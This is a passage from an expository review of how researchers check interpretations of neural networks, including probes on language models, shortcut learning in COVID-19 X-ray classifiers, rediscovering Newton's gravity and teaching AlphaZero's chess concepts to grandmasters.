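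| Which circles | Five of 56 possible frequencies | Periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers |
| Removing the circles harms addition | Yes | Yes |
| The network multiplies cosines and sines | Proposed, later disputed | Not isolated |
| How the network takes the remainder | A full turn returns to the start | A separate later step, not yet explained |

Circles alone would be weak evidence that the algorithm recurs. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in transformers, recurrent networks and even classical word embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned from how words occur together. Word embeddings do not perform addition, so patterns in text are enough to produce the periods. The study also proves that a strong periodic signal does not guarantee that a linear classifier can recover a number's remainder. The claim that language models use circles to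 add therefore depends on the edits.

Feucht and colleagues studied one model and only questions that involve counting forwards. To steer answers using the circles alone, they had to amplify the features to ten times their normal strength, which may have pushed the activations outside their usual range. They did not need this amplification when they copied activations between prompts.

### Places, truth and users

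Arithmetic problems have known right answers, but many other claims about language models concern facts that no simulator can generate, such as where a city is or whether a statement is true. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg reanalysed several published probes for such facts, comparing them with a floor based only on the text. For place names, a simple model predicted coordinates from counts of short letter sequences. Spelling alone carries a good deal of information about location. For example, a place whose name ends in "-abad" is probably in Asia.

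| What the probe reads | Floor from the text | Result of the published probes |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | *R*² of 0.61 | 63% to 77% of the headroom |
| Coordinates of places in the US | *R*² of 0.46 | 63% to 77% of the headroom |
| Coordinates of places in New York City | *R*² of 0.33 | *R*² of 0.22 and 0.36 |
| Truth, trained on number comparisons and tested on translations | 49% correct | 97% correct |
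| Truth, trained on cities and tested on negated translations | 50% correct | 96% to 99% correct |
| Age, gender, education and status of users | 92% to 98% correct | 94% to 98% correct |

Probes on Llama-2's activations recovered much more information about world and US places than can be predicted from the letters alone. Garg could not calculate the true ceiling for these probes and set it to 1, which can only understate the share of the gap between floor and ceiling that they recovered. However, a better model of the text could raise the floor and lower that share.

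For New York, even the larger model's score of 0.36 lies within the floor's 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Place names in the city often include boroughs or numbers, which are enough to explain the scores. These probes are therefore not evidence that Llama-2 has a map of New York, though it may have one.

The probes for user attributes read the activations of a chat model during role-played conversations. A classifier that counted words and phrases did about as well, and every probe score fell within the classifier's margin of error. The conversations had been written to reveal the attributes, so Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

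Even a probe that scores well above its floor shows only that information is present. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) compares this to throwing block letters into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent the word. Garg's results are comparable to decoding the Othello board, not editing it.

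### A second dataset in place of a simulator

In Othello, a simulator labels every position, and researchers can construct cases in which a shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a disc that has flipped since a player placed it. No program can label arbitrary statements as true or false, and nobody can list every cue in their wording that could serve as a shortcut.

Researchers can instead train a probe on one set of statements and test it on another. Suppose the first set contains comparisons such as "Sixty-one is larger than fifty-four". A classifier given only the text can use the wording of the numbers to answer correctly 97% to 99% of the time. These cues are useless for judging whether a Spanish word means "dog". The same text classifier's accuracy fell to 49% when it was trained on comparisons and tested on translations, while the probes reached 97%. By Garg's formula, the probes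 recovered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94%, of the headroom. The second set can therefore partly substitute for a simulator, because it breaks the link between wording and truth.

Negated statements help in the same way. A probe could judge "Paris is in France" by how closely Paris and France are associated, but it would then get "Paris is not in France" wrong. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements about cities recovered up to 98% of the headroom on negated statements about translations.

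A second dataset removes only the cues that it doesn't share with the first. All these statements are simple facts on which informed people agree, so the probes might be detecting what a knowledgeable writer would assert instead of truth. Distinguishing these possibilities would require statements about which most text is wrong, and someone who knows the right answers. Researchers can easily produce such cases with a simulator, but in language they have to find them.

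### From Othello to understanding

In *Does AI Understand the World?*, Andrew Ng (2023), a co-founder of the Google Brain research team, cited the Othello network of Li and colleagues as a compelling demonstration that language models build models of the world. He wrote that he had "little doubt" that models trained on human text do so too. He concluded that they understand the world to some extent, while noting that no agreed scientific test of understanding exists. He also cited other evidence, such as models that learn to follow instructions in English and can then follow them in other languages.

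The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell was more cautious. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), she writes that the original Othello study did not impress her because its two-layer probes might have computed the board state themselves. She was impressed when linear probes later succeeded, especially after she and her collaborators tried and failed to refute the result. But she wanted a world model to be abstract and efficient to use, as well as to have a causal role, and the evidence that the Othello network relies on many local rules made her doubt that it qualified. She compared the network to Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions by accumulating epicycles, and noted that the network could not easily adapt to a ten-by-ten board. She concluded that strong evidence for abstract world models in language models was still lacking.

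The newer work on arithmetic weakens part of this objection because it found components that are not tied to one narrow task. The same neurons add numbers, months and hours, and one feature works in both sums and citations. But a model can reuse addition in this way without having anything close to a general model of the world.

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) accept that networks may track states but question whether this amounts to understanding. They borrow an example from Douglas Hofstadter, in which falling dominoes form a computer that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, one domino never falls. Tracking every domino gives only the explanation that this domino's neighbours did not fall either. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, a fact that does not appear in any list of standing and fallen dominoes.

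Gupta and Pruthi object to the suggestion that a world model might also represent primality, because if any abstract idea can count as a state, the claim that a system has a world model becomes hard to falsify. They argue that tracking states is not enough to show that an AI system understands, but they don't argue that AI systems cannot understand. Their argument therefore counts against Ng's conclusion about understanding, but not against his claim about world models.

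Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, makes a different distinction, between systems that can only use the map they have and systems that can also make a new one. Two hypothetical systems have the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes, and both answer every question about the map correctly. When each receives a complete report of which places are connected in a new environment, one draws a new map and the other can only keep using the old one. No question about the original map would have revealed this difference.

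For Othello, this means the edits show that a trained network uses a representation of the board to predict moves. They do not show that the same network, once training has ended, could work out the rules of another game from examples. Wu accepts Ng's claim if it refers only to using a representation in this way. This seems the right reading of the evidence, and it also fits the poor results on the inductive bias probe, which tests what networks learn from new examples.

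Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, explain why a model may have one of these abilities without the others. People who can do something well can often also explain it and spot mistakes in it, so we infer one ability from another. That inference is risky for a language model, which runs many mechanisms in parallel, some more reliable than others. In one small example, Claude 3.5 Haiku got a sum right but gave an incorrect account of how it added.

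Ng's inference is easier to defend as two separate claims. The first is that training on prediction alone can produce a representation of the world that a network uses. Othello shows this, and one clear case is enough to refute the view that such training can never yield more than surface statistics. The second is that language models actually form such representations. *MetaOthello* argues that the Othello result probably reflects a general property of sequence models, because similar representations appear in other architectures, in chess networks and in language models, which represent space and time. It is therefore reasonable to expect world models in language models, but researchers still have to find each one.

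### How language differs from a board game

An Othello network does one task, whereas a language model has to share its parts among many. Someone who studied only questions about months could reasonably have expected the model to add modulo 12, and would have missed its general adder. Sharing may also depend on how much the tasks conflict. In *MetaOthello*, networks trained on two games represented the board in much the same way for both, but when the rules differed sharply, they settled early on one game instead of keeping both possibilities open.

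Othello transcripts list moves but not disc colours, so a network trained on them has to infer the colours. People who write text often state facts outright because they already know them, so a language model can learn that Paris is in France by reading it. This makes an accurate internal map easier to acquire, but weaker evidence that the model can discover how an unfamiliar world works. Wu treats learning from a description and learning from observations as different abilities. Text also contains errors and fiction, so predicting it well may require representing what its authors believe, whether or not it is true.

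Researchers can list every square of an Othello board and check whether a network represents them all, but nobody has such a list for the world that text describes. A successful probe for coordinates identifies only one of an unknown number of facts that a language model might represent. A failed probe may only mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable, as happened when researchers probed Othello networks for black and white discs.

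Researchers cannot run every input through a language model, as they could for modular addition. A larger model has more room for a general method but also for more rules of thumb, so size could affect the mechanism in either direction. The models in these studies all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may add differently. Even among the older models, the method described here cannot be universal, because Gemma 2's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, which the model needs further steps to combine.

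## Scientific data without a simulator to check against

When researchers train a network on measurements, they have no simulator that gives the true state behind each one. If they hope to learn something new from the network, nobody knows the right answer. They need another way to check a readout, and how good that check is depends on how much they already know about the subject.

### Recovering a law that was already known

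Researchers can first try a method on a real system whose laws are known. Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, did this with the motions of the Sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained a network on 30 years of positions at half-hour steps and kept the next three years for testing.

Their *graph network* treats each body as a point and each pair of bodies as a link. For every pair, a small neural network takes the displacement between the bodies and one adjustable number for each, and returns a vector **e**ᵢⱼ. The acceleration of body *i* is then

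**a**ᵢ = (1/*v*ᵢ) Σⱼ **e**ᵢⱼ, with **e**ⱼᵢ = −**e**ᵢⱼ,

where *v*ᵢ is that body's adjustable number. Training fitted these numbers along with the network's weights. The researchers then ran symbolic regression on 500 outputs of the small network. Out of more than 100 million candidate formulas, the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity was Newton's law of gravity.

The design already included much of the physics. The equation for **a**ᵢ is Newton's second law with *v*ᵢ as the mass, and the minus sign comes from the third law. The network received only relative positions, and training used random rotations so that it would learn to treat all directions alike. The design assumed that forces act between pairs of bodies, that they add up, and that one number per body is enough. The network still had to learn how the force depends on distance and mass, and what the masses are.

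Newton's third law alone reveals much about the masses. If two bodies pull on each other equally hard, then *m*₁*a*₁ = *m*₂*a*₂, so the ratio of their accelerations gives the ratio of their masses whatever the force law is. The Earth is about 81 times as massive as the Moon, so the Moon accelerates 81 times as much towards the Earth as the Earth does towards the Moon. The learned masses were off by 9.1% on average, and by 1.6% after the researchers replaced the small network with the formula and refitted the masses. The errors were largest for bodies that hardly affect the others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A body's mass cancels out of its own acceleration, so it can be inferred only from the body's pull on others.

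These assumptions probably explain why this network yielded Newton's law of gravity when the transformer trained on simulated orbits did not. Lemos and colleagues say that their result depended on these assumptions. They still conclude that the method can discover unknown laws, but the experiment does not show this, because they knew from Newton which assumptions to make. However, a scientist can have good laws of motion before having a law of gravity, so the assumptions did not give the method an unrealistic amount of help.

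The data also came from a model of gravity that astronomers have fitted to observations, which NASA's HORIZONS service uses to compute the positions. To some extent, the method therefore recovered the law used to generate its data.

The formula predicted the three test years better than the network it came from. With the refitted masses, it predicted them as well as Newton's law did with the correct masses. The formula did not match the network exactly because the preference for simple formulas had filtered out some of the network's errors, and this made it a better description of the solar system than the network was. Researchers could make this comparison without knowing the law in advance, since it needs only observations that the network has not seen. The comparison would not distinguish between two formulas that predict those observations equally well.

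The same approach has produced at least one new formula. According to *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics* (2025), the formula predicts the concentration of dark matter from the mass of nearby cosmic structures. The data came from a detailed simulation, so whether the formula holds for the real universe also depends on how accurate the simulation is. The approach's success with gravity makes the new formula more credible only if a short formula also exists for dark matter and the researchers again built in the right assumptions. Oh and Jin would call such a formula a candidate until independent theory or an experiment supports it.

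### Estimating the best possible score

Biology seldom has a short law to recover, but researchers may know enough about their measurements to work out how well a readout could perform. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg applied the floor and ceiling described earlier to scGPT, a large network trained on single-cell RNA sequencing data, which count the RNA molecules from each gene in each cell. A gene's counts vary between cells partly because the cells differ and partly because of measurement noise, which is worse when the sequencing is shallow.

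Garg asked whether scGPT's activations carry information about the real differences. In a standard statistical model, the variance of a gene's adjusted count in cell *i* is proportional to 1/*d*ᵢ + *b*, where *d*ᵢ is the sequencing depth and *b* is the gene's biological variability. The probe's target was

*T* = log Σᵢ 1/(1/*d*ᵢ + *b*),

which measures how much the cells together reveal about the gene's average activity.

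A probe can predict this target well without information about *b*. At a depth of 2, raising *b* from 0.1 to 2 cuts a cell's term in the sum from 1.67 to 0.40. At a depth of 0.05, the same change cuts it only from 0.050 to 0.045, so when depths are this small, depth alone almost determines the target. The floor is therefore the best prediction from depth alone, and the ceiling is the best prediction from depth and counts together.

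Nobody knows the true *b* for real cells, so Garg randomly split the cells of each dataset into two halves. He estimated *b* from one half and used that estimate as the target. The inputs for scGPT, the floor and the ceiling came from the other half. Without the split, the ceiling could have been high simply because the same counts were used for both the inputs and the target.

In one dataset the probe reached an *R*² of 0.81, but depth alone reached 0.60, so scGPT recovered 57% of the headroom. In another the probe reached 0.57 and depth alone reached 0.13, so scGPT recovered 52%. The raw scores alone would suggest that scGPT captured much more information about the first set of cells. Across four datasets, raw scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.81, and the share of headroom recovered ranged from 28% to 57%.

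These shares are rough. The ceiling is the best score that Garg's regression models achieved, so a better model could raise it and lower the shares. But Garg also compressed scGPT's activations to 64 numbers before probing them and did not compress the inputs to the floor and ceiling, which may have made scGPT look worse than it is. In simulations where the correct floor and ceiling can be calculated, the estimates came close to them. This supports the procedure, but the simulated genes follow the statistical model exactly, and real genes may not.

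### A confound that never varies

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way on similar data, which came from two places:

| Source of the X-rays | With COVID-19 | Without COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
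| Publications and websites | 408 | 0 |
| One US hospital | 0 | 112,120 |

Any systematic difference between the sources, such as the style of the letters that mark left and right, also separates the patients with COVID-19 from those without it. The networks did well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on images from hospitals around Valencia, Spain.

More images from the same two sources could not have revealed the problem. Let *S* be 1 for an image from the web and 0 for one from the hospital, and let *D* be 1 if the patient has COVID-19. In every training image *S* = *D*, so

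P(*D* = 1 | *S*, lungs) = *S*,

whatever the lungs look like. A network that only recognises the source makes no mistakes, and a million more images would leave the same two cells of the table empty. One popular remedy trains a network to ignore where an image came from. It fails here as well, because a network that ignored the source perfectly would also have to ignore the diagnosis.

To expose the confound, researchers need images from the empty cells, which they can make. DeGrave and colleagues first used saliency maps, which score each pixel's influence on the prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the markers, the edges of the image or the diaphragm. They then swapped the markers between an image with COVID-19 and one without. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a millionfold for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 280 for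 the positive one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the positive images, also raised the predicted odds.

This resembles editing an Othello network's board into a position that no game can reach, except that the researchers changed the input instead of the activations. It is good evidence that the explanations were faithful. But everyone already knew that the markers are irrelevant to the disease, and the swap did not show this. Suppose the maps had highlighted an unfamiliar texture in the lungs. Pasting the texture into other images would show that the network relies on it, but the texture could be a new sign of COVID-19 or a trace of a particular X-ray machine. Finding out which would take an experiment on patients, such as imaging people with and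 without the disease on the same machine.

Testing at new hospitals doesn't require guessing what the shortcut might be, but the results can mislead in both directions. Performance may fall for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. For instance, images in publications probably show unusually clear cases, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, and some patients who test positive have normal-looking lungs. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, and the gap remained. In Garg, a drop did have an unrelated cause. When simulated data became noisier, a probe's *R*² fell from 0.64 to 0.40, yet the share of headroom it recovered went from 78% to 82%. The data had become less informative, but the network was using the remaining information as well as before.

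A network may also keep performing well at a new hospital because both hospitals share the shortcut. Networks trained to recognise a patient's sex, or the direction the X-rays passed through the body, were also accurate at the new hospitals. If COVID-19 is more common among men in both places, a network can use sex as a clue in both. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that genuine signs of disease account for only a minority of their networks' performance. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much of the half of performance that remained at the new hospitals came from shared shortcuts.

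Researchers can also check a dataset for shortcuts before training a model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one image property, such as sharpness. If a detector's output separates the positive images from the negative ones, that property is a shortcut in the dataset. The detectors found shortcuts in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, an early public collection, but none in three collections curated by medical professionals. Those three could still contain shortcuts in properties that the detectors don't test.

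### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Interpretations are hardest to check when a network may have learned something no person knows. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human player. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found that its activations match many human chess concepts, although it was never trained on human games. But a probe trained on human labels can find only concepts that people already have. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) report that the accuracy of decoding such concepts from another strong chess network drops from as much as 85% in earlier layers to between 50% and 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers may use concepts that people lack, or they may just be computing which move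 to play.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts without human labels. AlphaZero explores many possible continuations before it moves. For a given position, the researchers looked for a direction in the activations, using as few neurons as possible, along which the continuation AlphaZero preferred scored higher than the worse ones at every step. They concentrated on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero chose different moves, since these were likely to involve something AlphaZero had learned only recently.

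They then filtered the directions in two ways. The first filter kept only concepts that could be taught to a student, an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates. Students trained on a concept's positions improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, even when the test used random positions, so part of the benefit was not specific to the concept.

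The second filter was for novelty. The researchers passed AlphaZero's games and grandmasters' games through the network, and kept a concept only if the main directions in the activations from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than those from the grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates. Because the filter relies on recorded games, an idea that grandmasters understand but rarely get to play might pass it.

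Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the final test. Each tried to solve puzzles illustrating three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Schut and colleagues never named or described any of the concepts to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
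| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first played it to g5, provoking a pawn attack, then retreated to e3. This seemingly pointless detour leaves Black's king exposed because the pawn has advanced, which makes a queen sacrifice work a few moves later. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four afterwards.

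The grandmasters went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles to solving 24 of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That error looks too small, because whole-number changes with this pattern and average have a standard error of at least 0.3 across concepts. Performance changed on ten concepts and improved on eight of them, and a fair coin tossed ten times gives eight or more heads about 5% of the time. The gain is probably real, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears, and Schut and colleagues present the study only as a proof of concept.

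It is less clear what the grandmasters learned. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, which is a sensible standard given the program's strength but might penalise an equally good alternative. The grandmasters may also have learned only that the puzzles required surprising, slow-looking moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but note that grandmasters look for hidden ideas anyway. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would help to settle this, but the study included such a control only for the student networks.

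The grandmasters' better scores also don't show that AlphaZero uses the concept. They saw example moves, which could be instructive even if the direction used to select them plays no part in AlphaZero's choices. Testing whether it does would require editing AlphaZero's activations along that direction.

Usefulness is also a better check in chess than it would be in most sciences. A chess plan that wins against the best defence is a good plan, and there is no further fact to check. A biologist who predicts better after studying a network's concepts might still believe in the wrong mechanism. Similarly, a doctor who learned to read the markers on X-rays might predict disease better but still be wrong about its cause.
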